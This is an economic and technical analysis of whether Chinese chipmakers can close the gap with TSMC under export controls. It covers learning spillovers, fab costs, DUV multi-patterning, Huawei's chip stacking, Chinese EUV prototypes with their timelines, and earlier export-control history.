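If experience with one node doesn't carry over to the next, each new node gives followers another chance to catch up. Irwin and Klenow found meaningful carry-over in only two of seven DRAM generations. When the industry moved from 16-kilobit to 64-kilobit chips, seven companies entered the market and five left, and the newcomers did well without earlier experience.

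Goldberg and colleagues found that experience does carry over between technologies in foundries. Making a wafer of a different technology adds 18 per cent as much experience as making one of the same technology. Their finding deserves more weight because their data are more recent and cover the kind of company at issue here. TSMC's record is consistent with it, since N2 has a low defect rate even though it is the company's first process with gate-all-around transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*.

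Another DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds lower learning rates once it accounts for companies making several products at once, and finds that learning is fastest early in a product's life. So on any single node, a leader should gain most from its head start in the first years. A follower that arrives late can close much of the gap quickly, but the leader will usually have moved to another node by then.

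### What a node costs, and who pays for it

In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the money would probably build four or more factories, including packaging plants. That is up to about $25 billion each. One factory at that price would cost SMIC two years of revenue at its current rate of sales.

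A factory this expensive has to make many wafers to keep the cost of each one down. Spread over five years, $25 billion comes to $5 billion a year. If the factory finishes 40,000 wafers a month, the building and machines alone cost about $10,400 per wafer, and at half that output the figure doubles. A chipmaker that is behind and has few customers therefore pays more per wafer, and even more per working chip if its yield is low.

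TSMC does not publish the cost of developing a single node, but its accounts give an upper limit. Operating expenses, which include research, sales and administration, were 7.8 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as 张 reported in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. That is about $3.6 billion a quarter, or just under $15 billion a year, spread across several nodes. TSMC plans to spend over four times as much this year on factories and equipment, so a rival that got the research for free would still have to pay most of the total cost.

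TSMC's customers cover that bill through the price of their wafers. The company has invested around 30 per cent of its revenue in recent years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. In the third quarter it spent $13.8 billion on plant and equipment and had about $15 billion of cash left over from its operations, enough to double that investment without borrowing.

Revenue from older nodes also helps TSMC absorb the high costs of a new node's first year. N3, N5 and N7 together brought in 71 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, while N2 brought in 8 per cent. TSMC had expected N2 to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of the year, or roughly $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion of profit on third-quarter revenue. The margin fell only from 67.7 to 66.4 per cent, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) reported.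 TSMC is also converting machines from N5 to N3, which lets it reuse part of an older factory for a newer node.

TSMC gives up some profit by pricing low to win volume and gain experience faster, and a follower has to compete with those prices. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese wafers would typically have cost 9 per cent more if TSMC had ignored the effect of current output on future costs. The difference for Chinese wafers was about 5 per cent.

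Customers also commit to a process years ahead. They make test chips while it is still in development, then design products around it while TSMC builds the capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that choosing a process isn't like buying milk from 7-Eleven, a phrase he borrowed from a customer. According to 张, Wei said in October that more customers were working with TSMC on A14 than had been on N2 at the same stage. Wei has an incentive to tell investors that customers can't easily leave, but Intel's trouble finding customers for its 18A process suggests that he is right.

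Intel also shows that money and volume are not enough, since it had plenty of both when its 10-nanometre process failed.

### Know-how that nobody has written down

In a process of 1,000 steps, about 90 per cent of chips survive if each step leaves 99.99 per cent of them undamaged, but only 37 per cent survive if each step leaves 99.9 per cent undamaged. The difference at each step can come from how often technicians clean a chamber, how long a wafer waits between two machines, or how engineers correct for a machine that drifts during the day. Nobody puts all of this in a manual, partly because engineers don't always know which details matter. Intel used to deal with this by copying a successful factory down to the smallest detail, a policy called Copy Exactly.

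In a 1971 book on how chip technology spreads, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, John Tilton wrote that much of what a factory learns can reach another one "only with technical assistance from the firm having the know-how". Irwin and Klenow also describe how IBM made the same memory chip in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont. Engineers from the two plants met periodically to compare what was ruining their chips, and yields rose at both. The plants needed these repeated comparisons even though they had the same owner and no reason to keep secrets from each other.

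Many observers expected TSMC's Arizona plant to fail because so much of chipmaking is learned on the job, but by September 2024 it was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets (Goldberg, 2024). TSMC could send its own engineers there, but it won't send them to SMIC.

Leading chipmakers also share know-how with the companies that build their machines. ASML and its competitors develop a new tool alongside the chipmakers that will use it first, and they solve those customers' problems before anyone else's. In 2012 TSMC and Samsung joined Intel in investing in ASML, partly to pay for EUV research. A chipmaker that buys the tool later gets one suited to another company's process, though the tool also works better by then.

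### What helps a follower

The leader has to find out whether an idea will work. Before EUV reached production, chipmakers did not know whether a light source could be bright enough or mirrors smooth enough. Anyone starting now knows that both are possible and which approach succeeded. SMIC can also learn from TSMC's finished chips by slicing them up and measuring them, as Ahmad and Wagner did with SMIC's. But these measurements don't show the temperatures, gases and timings used to make the chips, so a follower avoids dead ends but still has to develop its own recipe.

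Engineers who change employers bring some of those recipes with them. Liang Mong-song, once a senior research manager at TSMC, went to Samsung and then became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. After years of slow progress, SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019. It also had the advantage that it could still buy almost any DUV machine at the time.

It is hard to say how much hiring matters in general. Goldberg and colleagues list it as one possible reason learning crosses borders, but cannot separate its effect from those of the others. Irwin and Klenow found that companies learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Engineers mostly change jobs within their own country, so this is weak evidence that hiring is not the main way companies learn from each other.

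Machines may be a more important way for knowledge to spread. If TSMC and ASML fix a problem together, ASML can build the solution into the machines it sells to its other customers. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this could help explain the large spillovers they found, as could chip designers taking what they learned at one foundry to another. Even TSMC benefits from other companies' early work on tools. 张 reported that TSMC plans to wait until 2030 to adopt High-NA EUV, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough. By then, Intel will have spent years finding the technology's faults.

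State subsidy lets a follower sell at a loss until it has enough experience to compete. It helps more in chipmaking than in most industries, because the extra output it pays for also lowers later costs. But other countries subsidise chipmaking too. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much cheaper production was in each country than in Taiwan, after allowing for wages, quality and experience, and attributed that difference to production subsidies. The difference was 6.3 per cent for China, 6.6 for South Korea, 6.8 for Japan and 4.3 for the United States. These figures are averages for 2004 to 2019. They exclude research grants, but would include any other cost differences the model missed.

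Money alone has not been enough. Goldberg and colleagues found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They think China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of Taiwan and South Korea because it had less access to foreign technology than those two American allies.

#### Slower progress at the leading edge

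A new node used to double transistor density roughly every two years. TSMC now expects A14, which comes three years after N2, to be close to 20 per cent denser. For logic circuits alone, the figure is just over 20 per cent, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* page. The previous step was no larger. In 2024 TSMC projected that N2P, a refined version of N2, would be at least 15 per cent denser than N3E, according to AnandTech (2024).

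A lag of the same number of years leaves a smaller gap in density when density grows more slowly. When density doubled every two years, a company six years behind made chips with an eighth of the leader's density. If density rises by 20 per cent every three years, the same company has about 70 per cent of the leader's density. SMIC benefits from chasing a leader that improves more slowly, but it will not get the full benefit soon, because its next steps correspond to TSMC's moves from N7 to N5 and N3, which brought much larger gains.

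Besides raising density, a new node reduces power use. A14 should use 25 to 30 per cent less power than N2 at the same speed, which matters a great deal in a data centre. Although progress has slowed, the frontier has not become cheaper to reach, as TSMC's building costs show.

### What a tool embargo removes

An embargo on tools denies the follower both the machines and the experience built into them. It can also stop the toolmaker's engineers from visiting to install, repair and improve machines. If Goldberg and colleagues are right about how learning spreads, the embargo blocks one of the main ways a follower benefits from the leader's output. Chinese foundries also benefit less from that output when designers such as Nvidia cannot order advanced chips from them.

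An embargo on EUV machines also makes subsidies and experienced engineers less useful to China. Subsidies cannot buy a machine that nobody may sell, and an engineer who spent ten years perfecting EUV at TSMC cannot use that experience at SMIC, which has no EUV machines. The engineer's knowledge of transistors, etching or yield analysis remains just as useful. A separate 2022 US rule restricts American citizens and residents from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, but most of TSMC's engineers are neither.

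Multi-patterning, the substitute for EUV, also lowers the yield of large chips more than that of small ones. Suppose its extra steps double the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre. The yield of the 1.4-square-centimetre phone chip falls from 87 to 76 per cent, while that of the 6-square-centimetre AI chip falls from 55 to 30 per cent. The embargo therefore most hinders production of the large chips that the American government most wants to keep from China.

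SMIC's existing machines keep working under the embargo, and its engineers keep learning how to use them. Chinese chipmakers still know that 2-nanometre chips are possible, and the embargo does not speed up TSMC. It may well increase Chinese subsidies. It also gives SMIC a strong reason to use Chinese toolmakers' equipment in production and help them fix it, which SMIC lacked when it could buy the best foreign machines.

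## How could China close the gap?

While the embargo lasts, China has three ways to make better chips. SMIC can print finer patterns with DUV machines by adding steps, Huawei can stack chips, and Chinese toolmakers can try to build the EUV machines that ASML is barred from selling to China. SMIC already depends on the first method, called multi-patterning, and Huawei began selling phones with stacked chips in September 2026. Chinese EUV machines would help most but will probably take the longest to develop.

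### Finer patterns from DUV machines

The finest half-pitch a lithography machine can print is k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of its light, NA is the numerical aperture of its optics and k₁ is a process factor. Engineers can lower k₁ with better masks, better photoresist and carefully angled light, but not below the physical limit of 0.25.

| Machine | λ | NA | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | Half-pitch in practice | Distance between lines in practice |
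|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 36 nm | 38 nm | 76 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 13 nm | 26 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | 8 nm | 16 nm |

DUV has almost nothing left to gain from a lower k₁, since 38 nanometres already corresponds to about 0.27. The fins of the transistors on SMIC's N+3 process are about 32 nanometres apart, less than half the distance a DUV machine can print. Ahmad and Wagner worked out from their cross-sections how SMIC makes them with quadruple patterning:

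1. The DUV machine prints temporary lines 128 nanometres apart, which is easy for it.
2. Another machine coats the lines with a thin film. An etching machine then removes the film from all flat surfaces, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
3. A further etch removes the original lines. There are now two walls for every 128 nanometres, or one every 64.
4. SMIC uses these walls as the temporary lines for a second round, which leaves one wall every 32 nanometres.
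5. The factory etches this pattern into the silicon, using extra masks to remove the fins it does not need.

The fins in the processor cores are also consistent with a more complicated scheme with two printed pitches. Ahmad and Wagner inferred a printed pitch of 128 nanometres because the fins in the chip's memory cells are arranged differently, and a single 32-nanometre grid explains both arrangements.

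In theory, this method can place lines closer together than EUV can. Lines printed 76 nanometres apart would end up 19 apart after two doublings, compared with 26 for one EUV exposure. But the factory still has to cut the lines with further masks, and each cut needs precise alignment. If the lines and the gaps between them are each 16 nanometres wide, a cut of the ideal width can be off by at most 8 nanometres in either direction and still sever its line without touching the neighbours. ASML's best immersion machines align one layer with another to within about 2.5 nanometres, which leaves room for other errors. The Chinese machine that the industry ministry listed in 2024 had an alignment error of 8 nanometres, which would use up the whole allowance.

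#### What the extra steps cost

Quadruple patterning takes about ten main operations, plus two for each cut mask, while a single EUV exposure takes two, a print and an etch. If a wafer passes through 70 masks in 90 days, ten more masks keep it in the factory for almost two extra weeks, which also slows learning. If each extra mask ruins 1 per cent of chips, ten ruin about 10 per cent.

Estimates of the financial cost are poor. TrendForce (2025) cited a report that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers could cost up to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with a yield as low as 33 per cent. If TSMC's yield on the same chip were 80 per cent, each working chip would cost SMIC 3.6 times as much as it costs TSMC. However, those figures were for a process that SMIC was expected to finish in 2025, and N+3 turned out to be less dense than expected.

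SemiWiki, a website for chip engineers, carried a dissenting view that two rounds of DUV printing and etching are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and four rounds are cheaper than two EUV exposures. By its figures, two DUV rounds use half as much energy as one EUV exposure, and four use just under 85 per cent as much. ASML's immersion DUV machines also cost less, at nearly $90 million each compared with more than $200 million for its most advanced EUV machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The argument is plausible for individual layers but applies less well to a whole chip, where the losses from many extra steps multiply.

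#### How far SMIC could go

On N+3, SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest wiring layer. The next two wiring layers have pitches of 38 and 40 nanometres. Double patterning can reach about 38 nanometres, half the 76-nanometre limit of a single exposure. Shrinking either layer's pitch below that would require quadruple patterning there too, unless SMIC changed the layout of the wiring.

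Ahmad and Wagner sketched two possible successors to N+3, neither of which SMIC has announced. The dates in the table are rough estimates, based on the assumption that each step takes two and a half to three and a half years. That is longer than the little over two years SMIC needed to get from N+2 to N+3, because the next steps are harder.

| Process | Cell height | Distance between gates | Million transistors per mm² | Similar density to | Possible date |
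|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 | TSMC N6 | late 2025 |
| "N+4" | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 | TSMC N5 | 2028–2029 |
| "N+5" | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 | Intel 18A with its larger cells | 2030–2032 |

For N+4, SMIC would remove one of the five wires that run through each cell and push the transistors closer together. Intel and TSMC have both pushed transistors closer in this way, but with EUV. N+4 would arrive eight or nine years after TSMC's N5, so SMIC's lag would still be growing. For N+5, SMIC would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer so that it could widen some of the finest pitches on the front. It would then have to master thinning the wafer and aligning patterns on both sides. Even N+5 would be about 30 per cent less dense than TSMC's N2, which went into production in 2025.

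#### Where it stops paying

Most experts put the economic limit of DUV near the 5-nanometre class. Ahmad and Wagner think several layers of N+3 are already close to the practical limits of DUV multi-patterning. Frank Rohmund is a chief executive at Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. He said in July 2026 that DUV could produce some 5-nanometre-class designs but that China would struggle to compete commercially with it, according to Digital Citizen's *Zeiss CEO Says China Needs EUV Tools to Compete*. The experts Stokel-Walker consulted in October were also doubtful about going beyond what SMIC has now.

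Those judgements are about chips that compete with TSMC's in an open market, but Huawei can't buy from TSMC. At the yields estimated for the Ascend 950, one wafer supplies about 19 to 30 finished processors. If an advanced wafer costs Huawei $20,000, the logic silicon for each processor costs roughly $700 to $1,100. Epoch AI guessed that the version with fast memory costs about $20,000. Even if the price of a wafer doubled, the extra cost would be only 3 to 6 per cent of that. Phone chips leave much less room to absorb a higher wafer price.

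Machine time limits AI chip production more than money does. If a new process needs 20 per cent more DUV exposures, the same machines can finish about 17 per cent fewer wafers. SMIC would need more DUV machines to keep its output constant.

### Stacking instead of shrinking

Huawei calls its stacking method LogicFolding. It splits each block of circuitry, such as a processor core, between two chips and bonds the chips face to face so that their copper wiring joins directly. AMD already sells processors with extra memory stacked on them, but Huawei goes further by dividing the logic itself.

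The main benefit is shorter wires. A wire's resistance and capacitance both rise with its length, so the delay on a simple wire rises with the square of the length. Folding a square block into two layers shortens its sides by 29 per cent, which halves the delay of a wire running from side to side. The real gain in speed is smaller, because designers normally break up long wires with amplifiers. But shorter wires need fewer amplifiers and less power. Huawei calls the idea behind this the "tau scaling law", after the Greek letter engineers use for such delays.

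He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor unit, published test results and a roadmap in July 2026. According to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, Huawei claims that its LogicFolding technique raises transistor density by 55 per cent and power efficiency by 41 per cent without a better manufacturing process. In one test, the new chip matched the performance of the Kirin 9030 Pro at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1, in 62.5 per cent of the area. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage alone would cut it by about 33 per cent, which makes the efficiency claim believable.

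The chip went on sale in September as the Kirin 9050 Pro, so LogicFolding is already a commercial product, at least for phones. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the first phone to contain the chip performs 42 per cent better overall than its predecessor. Geekerwan, a Chinese technology channel, had a laboratory slice one of the chips open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the upper die appears to come from SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one from the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. In the fastest core, most of the circuits that calculate are in the upper die, directly above the small memories that feed them.

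#### What "equivalent density" means

Huawei plans to raise the clock speed of its fastest core from 3.1 gigahertz in 2026 to 4 in 2029 and about 5 by 2031. The 2027 chip was performing as expected in tests in October, according to Leiphone's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*. The 2028 and 2029 chips are still designs.

In the roadmap, Huawei also promises 215 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030 and 295 million in 2031, which it presents as equivalent to a 14A process. Foundries count the transistors in one layer of silicon, while Huawei counts all the transistors in the stack and divides by its footprint. With two layers, 215 million comes to about 108 million per layer, slightly less than N+3 has today. Ahmad and Wagner think Huawei would need a third layer, some use of EUV or a much denser DUV process to reach 295 million.

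Counting transistors by footprint is reasonable for a phone, where space is limited, but it is misleading as a comparison with TSMC, whose customers can also stack chips. By Huawei's method, the AMD processor that stacks an N2 chip on an N3P chip has about 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, over 50 per cent more than Huawei plans for 2031.

#### Heat, silicon and yield

Stacking concentrates heat, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. In Huawei's test, power fell by about a third and area by 37.5 per cent, so each square millimetre gave off about 7 per cent more heat. A phone can cope with that, but the heat rises further if Huawei uses the gain to raise clock speeds instead of saving power. AI processors already run close to the limits of their cooling, so stacking their logic will be harder than stacking a phone chip's.

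Stacking improves each chip, but it also uses more silicon, so SMIC can make fewer chips. If each of the two dies in Huawei's test had 62.5 per cent of the old chip's area, together they used 25 per cent more silicon than the old chip. Geekerwan found that about 80,000 vertical connections carrying power and signals to the stack, and the empty space around them, take up about 8 per cent of the lower die.

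The effect on yield depends on how the factory bonds the dies. It can test the dies first and stack only the good ones, or it can bond two whole wafers and then cut them up, which often puts a good die on a bad one. B. W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda, says Huawei chose to bond whole wafers because export controls are stricter on the machines that place single dies. The Austrian company EVG leads in wafer bonding machines, and the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech now make bonding equipment too.

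Bonding two dies together lowers yield, because a defect in either can ruin the pair, and the loss is greater for larger dies. At SMIC's rumoured 0.14 defects per square centimetre, a flat chip of 1.4 square centimetres yields 82 per cent, while two bonded dies of 0.875 square centimetres each yield 78 per cent. An AI die of 4 square centimetres yields 57 per cent, but a bonded pair yields only 33 per cent. Spare circuits would recover some of this loss. Huawei reports almost no losses from the bonding itself, according to unsigned notes on its paper at longform.social.

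*China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check* (Kuo, 2026) reports Zeiss's view that advanced packaging can improve a chip's overall performance but cannot fully replace EUV. Zeiss has a commercial reason to say this because it sells EUV optics, but the arithmetic supports it. Huawei is also cautious in public. *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, said just before the phones came out that the company still faced constraints.

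If Huawei keeps to its roadmap, by 2030 its phone chips will have roughly as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as chips made on TSMC's N3P process, but will use about twice as much silicon in the same footprint. That could narrow the gap in phone chips by several years. It would help less with AI processors and would not ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

### Chinese DUV, etching and deposition machines

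More DUV steps and more layers of silicon require more machines, so the volume gap will depend heavily on Chinese toolmakers. China reportedly planned to build about five of its new immersion DUV machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML supplied 131 in 2025, according to Financial News (2026).

The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that it took over engineers from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Its machine reportedly prints 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and can reach 7 nanometres with multi-patterning. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first machines in 2026 for trials on their production lines. Aishengna has not published the machine's speed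 or alignment error. Many critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries have held back production.

Chinese immersion machines could add substantial capacity even if they are slow, provided there are enough of them. If a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, a machine that exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs 80 per cent of the time could support about 1,400 finished wafers a month. ASML's fastest immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour, but 20 of the slower machines could still support almost 29,000 finished wafers a month, more than the lowest estimate of China's current advanced output. SMIC would probably use the Chinese machines for coarser layers first and keep its ASML machines for the finest ones, so it could benefit before the Chinese machines were good enough for every layer.

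Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume between 2028 and 2031, TrendForce reported. In *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) estimate that Chinese DUV machines will reach a harder milestone, large-scale commercial use for 7-nanometre chips, between 2032 and 2038. They measured how long ASML and its customers took to reach that milestone and added that time to comparable Chinese starting points.

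Their method probably overstates the delay. ASML was selling immersion machines long before anyone was ready to make 7-nanometre chips, so part of the delay was spent waiting for the rest of the industry. SMIC already has a 7-nanometre process and needs only a machine to replace ASML's. But Low and colleagues also note that Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could get ASML's. SMEE, for example, has sold almost none of its 90-nanometre machines. The early 2030s seems a fair estimate for large-scale use of domestic machines to make 7-nanometre chips, provided that Japanese parts remain available or Chinese companies replace them.

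#### Other machines

China's etching and deposition companies are much further along. Their machines matter more in multi-patterning than in EUV, since most of the steps it adds are etching and deposition. Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware.

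| Type of machine | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | over 40% each |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

These shares cover all chips, so they are weak evidence about the most advanced processes. Even so, Naura became the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment in 2025, ahead of the American company KLA. TrendForce reported that YMTC, which makes storage chips, bought about half its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 controls and is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines.

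Chinese toolmakers can also expect plenty of orders. Since the end of 2025, companies adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half the equipment from domestic suppliers. Goldman Sachs expects total spending on factory equipment in China to rise from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. But in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of YMTC, Naura and the design-software company Empyrean called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

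### The Chinese EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Engineers completed the machine in early 2025, and it fills almost an entire factory floor. It produces EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Huawei coordinates the project, which reportedly involves more than 3,000 researchers. The team used parts salvaged from old ASML machines or bought second-hand, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart to copy them. Low and colleagues noted that people in the project said building the machine would have been almost impossible without former ASML employees.

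Chinese companies and universities are also developing light sources. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up in Shanghai, presented one that produces 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company says that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and that commercial use is three to five years away.

| Requirement | Commercial standard | Latest Chinese reports |
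|---|---|---|
| Power of the light source | about 600 watts | 15 watts (Langdao Silex); about 100 watts (Harbin Institute of Technology) |
| Laser energy converted to EUV light | about 5.5% | 3.42% |
| Supply of parts | 5,100 suppliers to ASML | salvaged, second-hand and copied parts |
| EUV photoresist | available, mainly from Japan | research barely begun |
| Chips made with it | in volume since 2019 | none reported |

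The power of the light source determines how fast a machine can print wafers. If speed is proportional to power, a machine that prints 200 wafers an hour with 600 watts will print 33 with 100 watts and 5 with 15. The source also has to run day and night for months without its tin droplets fouling the mirrors.

The mirrors may be a harder problem. The best ones reflect about 70 per cent of EUV light, so after eleven mirrors only about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) reaches the wafer. At 65 per cent, less than 1 per cent would reach it, and the machine would run at less than half the speed. The mirrors must also be almost perfectly shaped, or they blur the pattern. Besides the optics, a production machine needs stages that move the mask and wafer in step to within a nanometre or so, flawless masks, and software to correct for heat and vibration.

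This is why many specialists are unimpressed by announcements about light sources. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* dismissed an earlier Chinese source as "little more than a lightbulb", 20 times weaker than Western ones and based on 15-year-old technology. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that the Korean company Esol had also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this meant little for commercial production. Ahn suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that the controls are pointless. This does not apply to the Shenzhen machine, which China kept secret.

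### ASML's path as a yardstick

ASML took well over a decade to get from its first demonstration machines to volume production. A consortium of American companies and laboratories began developing EUV commercially in 1997, and ASML joined in 1999. ASML shipped two demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, a full prototype in 2010 and its first machine for high-volume production in 2017. TSMC and Samsung started using EUV commercially in 2019, and TSMC's 5-nanometre process followed in 2020.

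Low and colleagues compare the Shenzhen machine with ASML's demonstration machines, because it depends on foreign parts and has not made chips. ASML's customers began 5-nanometre production 12 to 14 years after the demonstration stage. At the same pace, China would begin between 2037 and 2039. Another estimate uses the 23 years from the founding of the consortium to 5-nanometre production. If China's effort began in 2015 or 2021, that would give a range of 2038 to 2044.

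François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at UBS, wrote in September 2026 that China seemed "to be at a similar stage to ASML in 2004". A Tom's Hardware headline, *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, applied this to EUV, but the comparison fits DUV better because ASML shipped its first immersion DUV machine in 2004 and had not yet delivered an EUV machine. Volume production with EUV began in 2019, 15 years after that stage, so taken literally, the comparison would put China's in 2041.

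ASML is only one case, and China has some advantages that ASML lacked. Its engineers already know that tin droplets work, so they don't need to try xenon first, as ASML did. China can also buy parts through intermediaries, hire people who have built such machines, and steal designs. The government will pay even if the machine never makes a profit. Low and colleagues also expect increasingly capable AI to help with software, simulation and the analysis of experiments, though engineers will still have to test physical parts. China might also use a different light source. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to generate EUV light in a particle accelerator with a circumference of 100 to 150 metres, but that remains an academic project.

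Other differences could make China slower. ASML worked with leading-edge chipmakers and with two suppliers that were already among the best in the world, Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf. China has to develop many of its suppliers at the same time as the machine. SMIC also has less experience than TSMC had, and may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer.

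### When could Chinese EUV machines make chips?

The published forecasts differ by more than a decade, mostly because they are about different events.

| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's target, reported by Reuters | 2028 | working chips from the prototype |
| People close to the project, reported by Reuters | 2030 | the same |
| Dylan Patel, head of SemiAnalysis | by 2030 | machines not yet ready for commercial use |
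| Langdao Silex | 2029–2031 | commercial light source, not a whole machine |
| UBS | after 2036 | Chinese EUV machines |
| Low and colleagues | 2037–2044 | large-scale production of 5-nanometre chips |

According to DIGITIMES (2026), UBS and Zeiss estimated that China would need 10 to 15 years, or until 2036 to 2041. Ahn told The Star (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China could manage a one-off demonstration, which fits both the early and the late dates.

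A first working chip is plausible between 2028 and 2032, because it would need only one machine running for short periods and the Shenzhen prototype already generates EUV light. For volume production, the best starting point is ASML's record. ASML took 12 to 14 years from the same stage, which would put China's volume production between 2037 and 2039, counting from 2025. If China's advantages save a third of that time, production starts in 2033 or 2034. If weak suppliers add a fifth, it could start as late as 2042. These dates assume that the Shenzhen machine is comparable to ASML's demonstration machines, that the government keeps paying, and that ASML's controls on complete machines hold. If the prototype has exposed no wafers by 2028, the early part of the 2033 to 2042 range becomes much less likely. A new kind of light source or a large speed-up from AI could bring the date forward.

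The first chips from such machines would probably be 5-nanometre-class, which SMIC may have been making with DUV for several years by then. EUV would therefore mainly save SMIC steps and improve the yield of large chips at first. Even that would take many machines. Low and colleagues think Chinese companies could want more than 100 a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens. ASML is also advancing. In September 2026 it said a chipmaker had used its High-NA machines for a high-volume logic product for the first time, according to DIGITIMES.

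## How long did earlier leads over rivals under export controls last?

American officials have twice before tried to preserve a lead in chipmaking by restricting exports. The Soviet Union was still years behind when it collapsed in 1991. China was seven to ten years behind the United States in 1986, but by 2002 it was within two years. China narrowed the gap partly because, unlike the Soviet Union, it could buy most of the machines it needed.

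### China's catch-up, 1986 to 2002

Those Chinese figures come from *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the federal government for Congress. GAO staff spoke to more than 170 people in industry, universities and governments, and toured chip factories in Shanghai and Tianjin. They measured the gap by feature size, the size of the components on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre), and counted each reduction of about 28 per cent as a new generation.

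The gap in generations is therefore ln(C/U) / ln(1/0.72), where C is the smallest feature size made in China and U the smallest made in the United States. GAO's chart has five pairs of figures between 1986 and 2002:

| Reading | China (microns) | United States (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1986) | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Second | 3.00 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
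| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Last (2002, estimated) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

GAO treated two generations as three to four years, so five generations is roughly seven to ten years and one generation is two years or less. The chart also shows that China fell further behind before it started catching up. American companies reached 0.35 microns in the mid-1990s, so China did all its catching up in well under a decade.

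The figures describe what the machines in each country's best factory could do. The Defense Department thought they overstated how advanced China was and cited a 2001 study by RAND, an American research organisation. GAO replied that RAND had used data from 1997, while GAO's came from the factories in 2001. That is a good answer on the machines' capabilities, although one of GAO's sources was the president of SMIC, who had a strong incentive to make the company sound advanced.

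The achievement was only partly Chinese. GAO concluded that foreign companies, and the equipment they brought, had narrowed the gap. Of the eight newest large factories, Motorola owned one outright and five were joint ventures with foreign companies such as NEC and Philips. SMIC, then two years old, had the finest process of the eight, but it was funded from abroad and run by managers from Taiwan. Chinese toolmakers could not yet supply a modern factory.

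### Why the controls did not stop it

American companies needed licences to sell China advanced chipmaking tools, but they usually got them. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000, the Commerce Department approved 65 per cent of applications for equipment and returned most of the others without a decision. It refused only 0.4 per cent by value. Licences often limited what a factory could make with a machine, but American officials in China had not checked any chipmaking tools in five years.

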